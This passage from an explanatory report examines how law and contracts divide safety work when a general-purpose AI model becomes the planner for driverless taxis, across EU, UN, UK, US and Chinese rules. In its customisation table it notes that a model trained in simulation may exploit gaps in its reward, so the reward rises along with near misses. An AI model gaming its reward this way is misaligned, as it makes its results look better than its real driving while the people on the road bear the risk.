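A developer can also explicitly exclude use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a system for the EU market, that company becomes the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. "Provider" is the Act's word for the company that carries the duties. Meta's restriction on Llama 4's multimodal models might count as such an exclusion, although it exempts end users in the EU.

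### When fine-tuning makes the adapter a provider

Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a driving-software company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one, depending on how much computing power the fine-tuning takes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the company becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

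The usual estimate for the computing in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the small pieces into which the software cuts text, images and motion. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight to produce its output, a multiplication and an addition. It does about four more to work out how each weight should change.

Suppose the taxi company fine-tunes all 34 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. That takes 6 × 34 billion × 20 billion, or about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Assuming the base model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the fine-tuning took 0.14% as many. The threshold is 10²⁴ operations, about 245 times what the company used, so the company would need some 4.9 trillion tokens of driving data to reach it. A cautious company would also count the computing it spent on generating training data with the model, but that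 would hardly change the result.

Developers often don't publish how much computing they used. If the company can't find out or estimate the figure, it has to use a substitute. Freshfields, a law firm, gives this as one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The fine-tuning in the example uses about 12% of the lower substitute. The company would have to fine-tune on 163 billion tokens to reach that substitute.

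The summary at artificialintelligenceact.eu presents the substitutes as if they always applied. A company relying on it would think that using 200 billion tokens had made it a provider, although it had used only 1.4% of the computing that went into training the original model. It's worth asking the developer for the original model's computing figure, or writing down a reasoned estimate.

The duties also depend on who does the fine-tuning. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out that fine-tuning by the original developer, or on its behalf, never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. If Mistral trains one of its own models further for BMW, Mistral remains the provider. A company whose fine-tuning does create a new model owes duties only for its modification, so it does not have to document the original training.

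The test is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training, not its effect. Training on twenty billion tokens could be enough to teach a model to drive, or to make it worse at noticing crossing guards. A company below the threshold avoids a set of documentation duties, but this does not show whether its car is safe or make the developer responsible for the car.

### A victim's claim under the new Product Liability Directive

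Directive 2024/2853 governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products, so two identical taxis sold a week apart could come under different rules.

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. In technically difficult cases, a court can presume some of these elements or order a company to disclose evidence. This helps an injured cyclist who could never show what went wrong inside a model with billions of weights.

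The directive settles a long dispute by treating software as a product, whether it runs on a device or a remote server. The text at Lexaris says that a software developer, including the provider of an AI system, should count as a manufacturer. It also says that information, such as bare source code, is not a product. A model developer might argue that model weights are information too. That argument seems weak for weights that run in a car, because they determine what the car does, but no court has yet been able to apply the new text.

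Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a victim can claim against both the manufacturer of the whole product and the maker of a defective component. When both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either one, which can then try to recover a share from the other. The driving-software company is clearly a component maker, but it has a defence if the fault lay in the carmaker's vehicle design or instructions.

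Holding the base model's developer liable is harder. In the hypothetical taxi project, a victim would have to persuade a court that the teacher model was a component of the taxi, even though it stayed on a server and the taxi ran without it. The claim would be easier if the company had made the student by cutting down the teacher, or if the car called a hosted model while driving. Even then, the developer could argue that its model was sound until somebody fine-tuned it.

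A manufacturer also remains responsible for a product for as long as it controls it. It can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that can update a car's software is therefore responsible for more than the version it first sold. If another company substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, that company becomes a manufacturer itself.

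No contract can exclude or limit what these companies owe the victim. Anthropic's standard cap of 12 months' fees may limit how much a driving company can recover from Anthropic, but it cannot reduce the cyclist's claim against either company.

### Are free weights from a commercial company exempt?

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supply in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Companies can download Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 Super without paying, and the licence does not require them to provide personal data. Whether the exclusion covers Alpamayo 2 Super depends on what counts as a commercial activity.

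On the first reading, only the terms of the supply matter, so supplying the weights for free is not commercial even though the supplier is a company. This reading fits the purpose of the exemption, which is to avoid discouraging people from sharing software. It also gives the same result for a university and a chipmaker that publish identical files.

On the second reading, the supplier's business also counts. Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run driving models, and a free model that works well on those chips helps it sell more of them. The directive's definition of making a product available on the market supports this reading, because it covers supply in the course of a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The words "free of charge" would add little if giving a product away were enough to make the activity non-commercial.

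The second reading seems somewhat stronger for a company like Nvidia, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which is right. There is also a preliminary dispute about whether weights are open-source software at all when the developer withholds the training data. The AI Act's rule on dual licensing doesn't resolve the question, because the Act is a different law with a different purpose.

The cyclist can claim from the taxi's manufacturer under either reading. But if the developer is exempt, the manufacturer and the driving-software company have one fewer party to share the cost of compensation with.

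### The new UN rules

On June 24, 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals, such as EU members, the UK and Japan. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries outside that system, including the United States and China.

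Neither text yet replaces national law. The United Nations (2026) notice dated July 30 still called Regulation 185 a draft. It gives governments six months to object, so the regulation can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of them object. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* had expected it to enter into force about a month after the vote. Each country has to start its own process for adopting all or part of the global technical regulation, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, but may give notice that it can't.

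The rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The same source says manufacturers must validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The January draft used a competent and careful human driver as its standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the framework does not cover assisted driving.

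This approach suits learned software, because a developer could train a model to pass any fixed list of tests. But it requires the manufacturer to justify the whole system, including the base model.

The UN forum is still deciding who counts as the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a paper on the definition that Japan submitted in January 2026. In October, the UK and its approval agency discussed approving a driving system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with lamps and tyres. A supplier such as Wayve could then have its system audited once, and several carmakers could install it. But according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, the requirements are hard to split, companies may withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility may be unclear. The paper suggests sharing the safety-management requirements but still validating the system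 in each vehicle.

Two other October papers concern AI directly. Japan wants the forum to consider special requirements for driving systems built as a single model, partly because their crashes are hard to investigate. The Netherlands would instead regulate how a company manages its data, models, tests and changes, which would avoid a new approval for every model update. According to another GlobalAutoRegs page, a separate UN group is preparing a reference document on AI in vehicles for June 2027. For now, a manufacturer that uses a general-purpose model has to comply with rules that don't specifically provide for one.

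### The UK's authorised self-driving entity

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government has to authorise a car before it can legally drive itself. The authorisation names a company that has agreed to take responsibility for the car, called the "authorised self-driving entity". This can be the carmaker or the company that developed the software. It must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of keeping the car safe and within traffic law for as long as the authorisation lasts.

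The standard is that of a careful and competent human driver, worded almost the same as in the UN draft. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives. If nobody in the car has that role, a licensed operator has its own duties. The named company can be fined and can lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they require.

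A driving-software company that takes the role would therefore have to answer questions about a base model it did not train. The Act gives it no special right to get those answers from the model developer. If the developer refuses, the company has to find other evidence or choose another model.

Victims have a simpler route to compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The automated vehicle's insurer pays them first and can then claim against whoever was responsible, which might include a model developer. The EU's new liability directive does not apply in Great Britain, so the insurer's claim would depend on older product liability law, which was not written with software in mind.

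The 2024 Act is not yet fully in operation. The government plans to complete this in the second half of 2027 and to issue permits for small passenger services before then.

### Self-certification and defects in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can test vehicles and investigate afterwards. The standards cover areas such as brakes, lamps and crash protection, but none specifies how well driving software must drive. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 of the standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs. States add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless testing and taxi services.

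NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) opened a discussion of how to regulate the driving system itself. In October 2026 the agency was still working on voluntary guidance, which might include chapters on safety cases and safety management. The public comment period was set to run until July 31, 2027. Federal law does not yet require a safety case, but an American manufacturer may need one for its customers, its insurers or a state.

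Federal law requires a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect to notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a free remedy. This duty applies even if the vehicle meets every standard, so a planner that reacts too late to children could be defective even though no standard covers it.

The vehicle's manufacturer is responsible for the equipment it installed, whoever made it. If the same defective equipment is in vehicles from several manufacturers, the equipment's maker must also report the defect. NHTSA took the position in 2016 that software is vehicle equipment. Under that position, a supplier that sells one driving system to several carmakers is subject to NHTSA's authority.

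It is less clear whether a base model's developer makes vehicle equipment. Nvidia made Alpamayo for driving, which supports the argument that it does, but Nvidia expects others to distil the model before it goes into a car. The argument is even weaker for a general language model on a public website. NHTSA can still ask the carmaker what is in the car.

Victims sue under state law, and in many states the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product's design defective. Under such a rule, a developer that publishes weights and has no further contact with the driving company is fairly well protected, but one that sends engineers to help with fine-tuning, as Mistral does at ASML, would be more exposed.

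Several bills would change the federal rules. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, as introduced in the House, would require a safety case for automated driving systems. It would also let a manufacturer sell up to 90,000 vehicles a year that are exempt from some safety standards, compared with 2,500 now. The AMERICA DRIVES Act concerns driverless trucks, and the Stay in Your Lane Act would make manufacturers define where their systems can drive safely and restrict them to those conditions. Bills change a great deal in Congress, and a company has to plan under the existing statute until one becomes law.

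### Does the US connected-vehicle rule cover a Chinese base model?

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a national security rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. From model year 2027, manufacturers may not knowingly sell passenger vehicles in the US that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The ban covers software that runs on the vehicle's main processors and directly enables either its outside communications or an automated driving system. It does not cover vehicles above about 4.5 tonnes, such as heavy trucks.

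The rule doesn't mention base models. Whether it covers an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen depends on where the model runs and what the driving company does with it.

If the company uses Qwen on a server to label recordings, the rule probably does not apply, because Qwen never runs in the car. The same should hold for a teacher model whose American student model starts from random weights. A strict official could still say that a Chinese company had helped to "develop" the student by supplying its training data, but that would be a very broad reading of the word.

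A student model that starts from Qwen's own weights and drives a Level 4 taxi is much more likely to be covered by the rule. The company might claim the exception for open-source software, but this requires the complete human-readable source code to be available, and weights are not human-readable in that sense. The exception also ends when a company modifies the software for its own purposes and doesn't share the result, as when it fine-tunes a model and keeps the new weights secret.

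A better defence is the rule's exemption for software that was designed, developed or supplied before March 17, 2026, provided that no company under Chinese control maintains or alters it afterwards. A company that downloaded the weights before that date and has done all later work itself may be able to rely on this exemption. It needs a record of the download, and it could not use the exemption to adopt a newer Qwen version.

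The rule's definition of automated driving starts at Level 3, so a Level 2 planner falls outside that part of the rule. If an update later raises the car to Level 3, the company must consider whether that part applies when the car is already on the road. Companies can ask the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion, which is much cheaper than replacing a base model after testing.

### China's approval rules

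In China, a carmaker needs permission from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology both to make cars and to sell each model. The ministry tightened its supervision of assisted driving in February 2025. Carmakers must test these systems properly, describe their limits honestly and make sure the driver stays attentive.

For Levels 3 and 4, China uses a pilot scheme that four ministries set up in November 2023. The carmaker applies together with the organisation that will use the vehicles, and if approved, they may operate the vehicles only on specified roads. The permission can be narrow. Of the two Level 3 cars approved in December 2025, one could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing.

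The ministry has drafted permanent, mandatory national standards for assisted and automated driving, which are planned to apply from 2027. China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national regulation for automated driving builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that prepares a safety case for Europe could therefore reuse some of it in China, but would probably face extra requirements.

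These rules give the developer of a base model no direct role in approval. The carmaker has to prove its own ability to develop and check the system, even if it started from someone else's weights. After a crash in the pilot, insurance pays first, and the organisation using the vehicle covers what remains of the vehicle's share. That organisation can then claim against others who were at fault, including the company that developed the driving system. A base-model developer would probably face a claim only at that stage, from a company that had already paid.

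## Writing the contract that divides safety work

The law usually makes the carmaker prove that a vehicle is safe, but gives it few rights to information from the developer of the base model. The carmaker and the driving-software company must therefore get that information, and any help with repairs, by contract. Car suppliers already divide safety work with two tools, the development interface agreement and the "safety element out of context". Both suit parts such as brake controllers but would need changes to fit a base model.

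### The development interface agreement

ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement when companies share the development of a safety-related part. The agreement assigns each safety task to a company and sets out which documents the companies exchange. For a brake controller, the carmaker might analyse what happens to the car when braking fails, while the supplier shows that the controller meets the resulting requirements. Without an agreement, each might assume the other had tested the connection to the pedal.

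The same idea appears under other names. Volvo Cars and Luminar's *Framework Purchase Agreement*, signed in 2020 for a lidar sensor, relies on an engineering statement of work with a "job split" between the companies. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, also lists a clause on shared development in its contents (ISO, 2022). The division of work therefore has to cover poor performance as well as broken parts.

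The agreement works well between a driving-software company and a carmaker because both still have work to do when they sign. But a model developer may have finished its work years before they sign, and the developer of a freely downloaded model has signed no agreement. Feakins and colleagues ask what safety specialists and model providers owe each other, and do not answer the question.

### The safety element out of context

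Suppliers sometimes develop a part before they know which vehicle will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier works from assumed requirements, and the buyer must check them against the real vehicle.

Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what such a part needs. The supplier records how it expects the vehicle to use the part, including timing limits and the vehicle's own safety mechanisms, and what connections and environment it expects. It derives safety requirements from assumed hazards, analyses how the part could fail and shows that the part meets the requirements under those assumptions. A safety manual explains how to install, configure and test the part. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, says the manual covers the constraints and required activities for using the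 part.

Suppose a chip supplier assumes that the car will react to a warning signal within 50 milliseconds, but the car takes 80. The buyer has to make the car react faster, choose another chip or show that the extra 30 milliseconds do no harm.

The method is difficult even for simple parts, according to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), which gives the example of a flat electric motor. A car might have a motor at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Analysing all the possible arrangements is harder than analysing one actual design.

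This method usually fits a base model poorly, even though the developer also builds it without a particular vehicle in mind. McDermid and colleagues compare the method to the evaluations that AI developers run on their models, but the developer of a general-purpose model has usually assumed nothing about braking distances, camera positions or school zones, so the buyer has no assumptions to check. If the training process is secret, the buyer can't repeat the failure analysis. A developer that disclaims all warranties also hasn't agreed to act as a safety supplier.

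The documentation for a model made for driving comes closer to a safety manual. Nvidia publishes Alpamayo 2 Super's camera inputs, path length and test scores, which would be useful in such a manual but are not safety requirements derived from hazards.

ISO/PAS 8800 is little help with a teacher model on a server. It leaves out AI developed outside the vehicle. According to ISO, it also has no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, and a teacher model is arguably such a tool.

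The driving-software company can avoid part of the problem by applying the method to its own product. It treats the base model as raw material with no safety record, and supplies the finished planner and runtime check as the safety element. In the driverless-taxi project, it might state that the planner assumes seven cameras at given heights, a top speed of 50 km/h and brakes that can slow the car at 7 metres per second squared. If the carmaker mounts a camera 20 centimetres higher, its engineers know they have to test again, though they still don't know what the base model learned in training.

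### Published supply agreements

Companies listed in the United States must file some major contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. They may black out terms they treat as private and consider immaterial to investors.

Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains its agreement to build robotaxis for Uber, which committed to at least 20,000 vehicles, subject to conditions. Nuro supplies the driving software. Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026), also with Uber, provides for up to 50,000 robotaxis using Rivian's own driving system. These contracts and the Volvo–Luminar agreement cover vehicles and sensors rather than general-purpose models, so a company licensing a base model can apply their terms only by analogy.

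### Permitted use and operational design domain

A model developer wants the contract to permit only a narrow range of uses, because it can't vouch for uses it never tested. But a driving-software company doesn't want to renegotiate it whenever the company adds a city.

Rivian and Uber agree on a separate plan for each deployment, which covers its location, performance levels, safety standards and incident response. Volvo Cars and Luminar put an operating assumption, highway use at up to 70 km/h, into the contract itself.

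A model licence could permit one job, such as training a planner for driverless taxis, and list the operational design domain in an attachment. The company using the model would notify the developer before adding a city, and the developer could object within 30 days if it knew of a relevant weakness in the model. The developer would not be asked to approve the domain, since it knows too little about the vehicle.

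Using the software in a new country should require more evidence. McDermid and colleagues ask whether differences between French and German roads, or between American and British roads, could cause the software to plan unsafe paths. Engineers would have to check whether the signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are large enough to detect at the same distance.

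### Evidence and audit

The driving-software company needs a description of the training data, a list of known failures and the evaluation results from the model's developer. The developer may worry that competitors or copyright claimants will use this information.

Lucid must make commercially reasonable efforts to give Nuro the information Nuro needs for its safety case, but only information Lucid already has. A similar limit in a model licence could leave the company with very little. For example, a developer that never tested its model on scenes with partly hidden children would have no results from such tests to share. The licence should therefore list the documents the developer must provide and require it to run an agreed number of new tests on scenes the company supplies.

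The safety case for the Lucid vehicle should also show that the test tools and databases used to produce its evidence are credible. A company that uses a base model as a simulator or critic would need to show that the model is credible too. The agreement cites "ISO 24418" alongside ISO 26262, apparently a mistake for ISO 21448. Having an engineer read the lawyers' draft would help catch such errors.

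A developer can describe its training data by type, country, date and filtering method without releasing any images. It can also check whether the data included the company's test scenes. The company sends a digital fingerprint of each scene, and the developer reports any matches. The fingerprints have to match cropped and compressed copies of a scene, or the check will miss many of those copies.

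McDermid and colleagues suggest building on HAZOP for known failures, though they regard adapting it to general-purpose models as a research problem. In HAZOP, engineers use prompt words to look for dangerous departures from what a system should do. For a planner, "omission" could mean that no path arrives, "commission" that the car brakes for a shadow, "too much" that it takes a bend too fast, and "other than" that it chooses the wrong lane. A licence can require the developer to sort its known failures under these words, but it can't ensure that the list is complete.

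Engineers can use a score from a general evaluation to decide where to look for problems, but they can rarely use it as a failure rate in a vehicle's safety case. McDermid and colleagues point out that attempts to bypass a model's safeguards may have success rates in the tens of percent, while safety engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours.

The company will also want to verify what the developer tells it, but the developer won't want customers to see its training records. An independent auditor, bound to secrecy, could inspect the records and report only the answers to agreed questions. After a serious crash, the auditor would get wider access.

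The audit clause needs a record-keeping rule, because an auditor can't inspect files that the developer has deleted. During each deployment and for a period afterwards, the length of which is redacted, Rivian must keep the original documents it relied on to meet its safety-plan commitments.

### Who may use the fleet's data

The published contracts offer little guidance on whether a developer may train its next model on a customer's recordings. Volvo Cars and Luminar agreed only to work out "mutually agreeable" data-sharing arrangements later. Rivian and Uber's contract distinguishes between data from the vehicle, its sensors, its occupants and Uber's platform, but the whole article on data sharing is redacted. Elsewhere, one sentence reads "Company shall not use any", followed by a redaction.

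A sensible starting point is that the company owns its recordings and the developer may not train on them. The company can release selected clips to help the developer reproduce and repair a fault. If the developer wants to train on those clips, it should pay for them or supply the improved model on the same terms. The company must also have the right to share images of the people in them. The two sides have to settle this before the first upload, because deleting a recording does not remove what a model has learned from it.

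The contract should also settle who owns the fine-tuned weights. Under the Volvo–Luminar terms, the company that does the work owns the resulting intellectual property. The same rule in a model licence would give the driving-software company the rights in its changes, but not in the base model.

Some ordinary software warranties are hard to apply to a model. In a 2021 agreement with Magna, the lidar supplier Innoviz promised that its software had no functions that would cause unwanted data leaks, changes to data or "functional extensions". A model developer could promise that the program running its model sends no data out, but it could hardly promise that the model has no unwanted abilities, since a general-purpose model has many abilities that a car does not need.

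### Frozen versions and the support period

The driving-software company wants the version it tested to stay the same, while the developer wants to maintain as few old versions as possible.

TTTech Auto's *General Conditions of Sale and Delivery of Services* (2025) define an update as a change that fixes defects without changing the software's "overall utility, functional capability or application". This definition suits ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct one line, but retraining a model to recognise school buses earlier may also change how it reacts to lorries. A model licence should therefore count a new version as an update only if its behaviour on an agreed set of scenes stays within agreed limits. Even then, the developer would deliver it as a separate version and keep the old one available.

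Car contracts can last a long time. The agreement between Volvo Cars and Luminar runs for at least 15 years after Volvo stops building the cars it covers. With six years of production, that makes at least 21 years. Rivian and Uber agreed on an initial ten years, but for vehicles Uber has already bought, some terms continue as long as the vehicles remain active on its platform.

A model developer is unlikely to promise repairs for 21 years. It could instead offer five years of repairs, then deposit the weights and training tools with a third party. It could also keep warning customers about dangerous faults for as long as the cars are in use, which costs far less than maintaining an old model.

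### Notice of defects

Under the Volvo–Luminar terms, Luminar must promptly notify Volvo if it has reason to believe it has information about an actual or potential defect, even if it has not told any authority. It must also tell Volvo when it gives an authority information about the product or a comparable or derivative one.

The rule on comparable products would be useful in a model licence, because a developer may discover a fault in one model that also affects related models. But large developers see too many strange outputs to report them all. The clause could cover faults that the developer can reproduce in the supplied version and that affect vision, spatial judgement, timing or refusals. It could require a first warning within two working days and a fuller account later. It should also state that a warning is not an admission of liability, since a developer that fears a lawsuit may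 delay giving one.

Customers should report faults to the developer too. Lucid and Uber must promptly tell each other about potential safety defects, and must set up a way to share information with Nuro.

### Authority over safety-relevant changes

The contract between Volvo Cars and Luminar gives Volvo nearly complete control. Luminar, the supplier, needs written consent to change the product or even to move part of its production within the same factory. Volvo alone decides whether to recall cars.

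Lucid has much less control over the driving software in its vehicles. It must give Nuro the access needed to send updates, but doesn't test, validate or install them itself, and accepts no liability for their defects. This spares Lucid work it may be unable to do. But Lucid still has to file the legally required defect reports for the vehicle, so it could have to report a fault in an update it never tested.

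Lucid and Uber have a joint committee that must decide unanimously. Disagreements go to senior executives and then to arbitration. That procedure is too slow for a safety fault such as a planner that has stopped responding to crossing guards.

In the taxi project, the contract could let the driving-software company, the carmaker or the operator stop new trips immediately. Trips could restart only after the driving-software company presented evidence and the carmaker approved it. The model developer could warn the others and withhold new versions, but could not change or switch off the version in the cars. The operator loses money during each stop, so it may want compensation if another company stops the fleet without a reasonable basis.

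### Indemnity, liability caps and insurance

An indemnity, a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims, settles only which company finally pays.

Lucid had to obtain from Nuro an indemnity for claims connected with the driving system and a promise to carry insurance. Redactions hide the details of both. Lucid's agreement with Uber also states that Nuro is not Lucid's subcontractor. Lucid is fully responsible for its subcontractors' work, so without that sentence it might have had to answer to Uber for Nuro's mistakes.

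Rivian takes on more, since its warranty covers both its own work and the design of components it builds into the vehicle. If one of those components used another developer's model, Uber could presumably hold Rivian to that warranty. The contract also covers claims in which both companies owe an indemnity, but how they share the cost is redacted. The liability cap, probably the figure that another company negotiating such a contract would most like to see, is also redacted.

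Suppose a model developer earns $2 million a year from a licence and caps its liability at one year's fees. A fault in its model keeps 3,000 taxis off the road for 30 days, and each taxi loses $200 a day. The loss is $18 million, but the developer pays at most $2 million, even if it was entirely at fault. But without a cap, a developer could lose far more than it earned from the licence, and many would refuse to sign.

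A compromise is to keep the ordinary cap on the developer's liability but set a higher one, backed by insurance, for faults that the developer knew about and failed to disclose. The developer can control that risk by disclosing what it knows. The driving-software company would insure against crashes in general, because it chooses how to use the model.

The companies also need a way to decide who is at fault for a failure. Lucid and Uber check whether a failure arose at the boundary between vehicle and software. One sign that it did is that engineers can't reproduce it in an otherwise sound vehicle without the driving software. The companies then share responsibility for correcting the problem according to their relative fault.

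Engineers can't remove a base model from a planner in this way, but they can run the same scene through the original base model, the fine-tuned teacher and the student. If all three output a dangerous path, the fault probably came with the base model. If only the student does, the fault probably arose during distillation. The comparison requires frozen copies of all three models, and it works only if the base model can already output paths.

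Finding what caused a recall may take months. While the two companies disagree, Volvo can demand an interim payment from its supplier towards the cost of the recall. The payment is not an admission by either side of what the supplier will finally owe. The supplier's share is redacted.

The carmaker should also be careful about insisting on a particular base model. Under the Volvo–Luminar terms, a supplier is not responsible for defects caused solely by a sub-supplier that Volvo told it to use. A driving-software company could ask for the same protection if the carmaker chose its base model. The terms also forbid the supplier from including software that would bind Volvo to other licence terms, unless Volvo consents in writing. A similar clause could cover a planner that contains part of an open model.

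### Exit

Rivian and Uber generally have 90 days to correct a serious breach before the other side can end the agreement. The company in the earlier example needed 203 days, more than twice as long, to replace its teacher model.

A developer needs to be able to withdraw if a customer misuses the model or stops paying. It could immediately stop supplying new versions and allowing new uses, while the customer kept the right to run versions already in vehicles. The customer could also keep using the teacher for safety repairs until it had tested a replacement, for up to a year. The licence should cover what happens if either company gets a new owner, since a change of ownership allowed OpenAI to cancel its contract with Cursor. Under Rivian's agreement, a change of control counts as a transfer, and Rivian may not transfer the agreement to a direct competitor of Uber.

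### Ten tasks and four companies

In the tables for the driverless-taxi project, R marks the company responsible for a task, and A marks the company that approves the result. S marks a company that supports the work, I marks one that is informed, and a dash marks one that has no agreed role.

With open weights, the model developer has no contract with the other three parties. An asterisk marks a task that the driving-software company can do only from the outside.

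| Safety task, open weights | Model developer | Driving-software company | Carmaker | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the operational design domain | – | R | A | S |
| Describe the base model's training data | – | R* | A | – |
| List the base model's known failures | – | R* | A | – |
| Customise the model and record changes | – | R | A | – |
| Build and test the runtime check | – | R | A | I |
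| Write the safety case | – | R | A | S |
| Release a software change | – | R | A | I |
| Monitor the fleet | – | S | A | R |
| Warn of faults found later in the base model | – | R* | I | I |
| Repair the base model | – | R* | A | I |

A negotiated licence could divide the same work as follows.

| Safety task, negotiated licence | Model developer | Driving-software company | Carmaker | Operator |
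|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the operational design domain | I | R | A | S |
| Describe the base model's training data | R | A | I | – |
| List the base model's known failures | R | A | I | – |
| Customise the model and record changes | S | R | A | – |
| Build and test the runtime check | – | R | A | I |
| Write the safety case | S | R | A | S |
| Release a software change | I | R | A | I |
| Monitor the fleet | I | S | A | R |
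| Warn of faults found later in the base model | R | I | I | I |
| Repair the base model | R | A | I | I |

When the company uses open weights, no upstream developer is responsible for four tasks: describing the training data, listing known failures, warning of later faults and repairing the base model. Some of these gaps are more serious than others. With the weights, the company can test for failures itself, and it may know better than the developer which driving scenes to try. It can also work around some faults by training the model further. But it can describe the training data only as far as the developer has published the details, and it may never hear about a fault that another user reported privately.

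The dash means that the taxi company can't require Nvidia to publish warnings or better versions of Alpamayo, though Nvidia may still do so. The driving-software company should therefore assign an employee to watch for new versions and public fault reports, and the carmaker should ask who that employee is.

### Should the deploying company bear all the responsibility?

There is a good case for placing all the responsibility on the company that puts the system on the road. That company chooses the model's job, tests the finished vehicle and can reject a model it can't assess. Regulators and injured people would also know whom to approach. A developer that publishes a model's weights for free may not know somebody is using them in a taxi, and might stop publishing if it had to answer for every use.

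McDermid and colleagues call safety work on a general model "upstream" and work on its actual use "downstream". Their account of downstream safety supports part of this case, because the same machine can need different safeguards in different places. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses when touching people. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance starts. The robot's developer can't choose between these safeguards without knowing where the robot will work.

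But making a company responsible for a fault does not enable it to find the fault. Suppose a model developer used a filter that removed most pictures of children from its training data to protect the children's privacy. The taxi company might notice that its planner recognises children late, and add recordings of children. It would not know that the same filter had also removed most pictures of school buses. The developer could look up the filter in its records and retrain the model. It might also have heard about the problem months earlier from a customer that makes warehouse robots.

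A shared base model can also undermine a backup. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and that a weakness in a base model could affect both a system and its safeguard if both are built from it. Using separate suppliers helps only if their products differ in these respects. In 2023, Continental agreed to develop hardware and a fallback system for Aurora's self-driving vehicles. If two companies with such an agreement built the main system and the fallback from the same open model, both systems might miss the same child. The companies could discover the shared model by comparing their suppliers, but only the models' developers could say whether two differently named models had been trained on the same data.

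The deploying company should answer to the public for the vehicle, since it decides whether the vehicle drives. The developer can still answer to its customers for things that only it can do, such as describing the training honestly, passing on warnings and making the repairs it has promised. A developer that gives its model's weights away has promised none of this, and it would be unreasonable to hold it to these duties.

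McDermid and colleagues propose a safety case with separate parts for the general-purpose model, the model adapted to one purpose and the complete system. They also suggest that national AI regulators share what they know about general-purpose models with the regulators of particular industries. This sharing could help a company that uses open weights, but it would not replace a developer's duty to warn. If the safety case depends on facts about training that the company can't obtain, the company should choose another model or use this one for a less critical task.

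## Customising the model and recording what changed

A driving-software company may never learn how a developer trained the base model, but it can record everything it does to the model afterwards. In the invented driverless-taxi project, the company freezes a version of the base model, prepares driving data, fine-tunes the model and trains it further in simulation. It then distils the model into a small planner and compresses the planner for the car's chip.

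The table assumes that the company holds the weights. Otherwise it has to ask the developer for the training settings.

| Step | Who controls it | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the base version | The company | Engineers use different files under one name | Old test results no longer repeat |
| Prepare driving data | The company and the maker of its labelling tool | Labels cite causes the car could not have seen | Explanations mention absent objects |
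| Fine-tune | The company | The model loses earlier skills | Scores fall on tests unrelated to the new data |
| Practise in simulation | The company and the simulator's maker | The model exploits gaps in the reward | The reward rises, and so do near misses |
| Distil | The company; also the teacher's host, if there is one | The student copies the teacher's faults | Both fail in the same scenes |
| Compress | The company, with the chipmaker's tools | Rounding changes close decisions | The full and compressed versions choose different paths |

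### Freezing the base version

A product name does not reliably identify a model. Nvidia released Alpamayo-R1 in December 2025 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 after the CES trade show in January. By August 2026, Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) listed an Alpamayo 1 Nano, which appears to be the same model.

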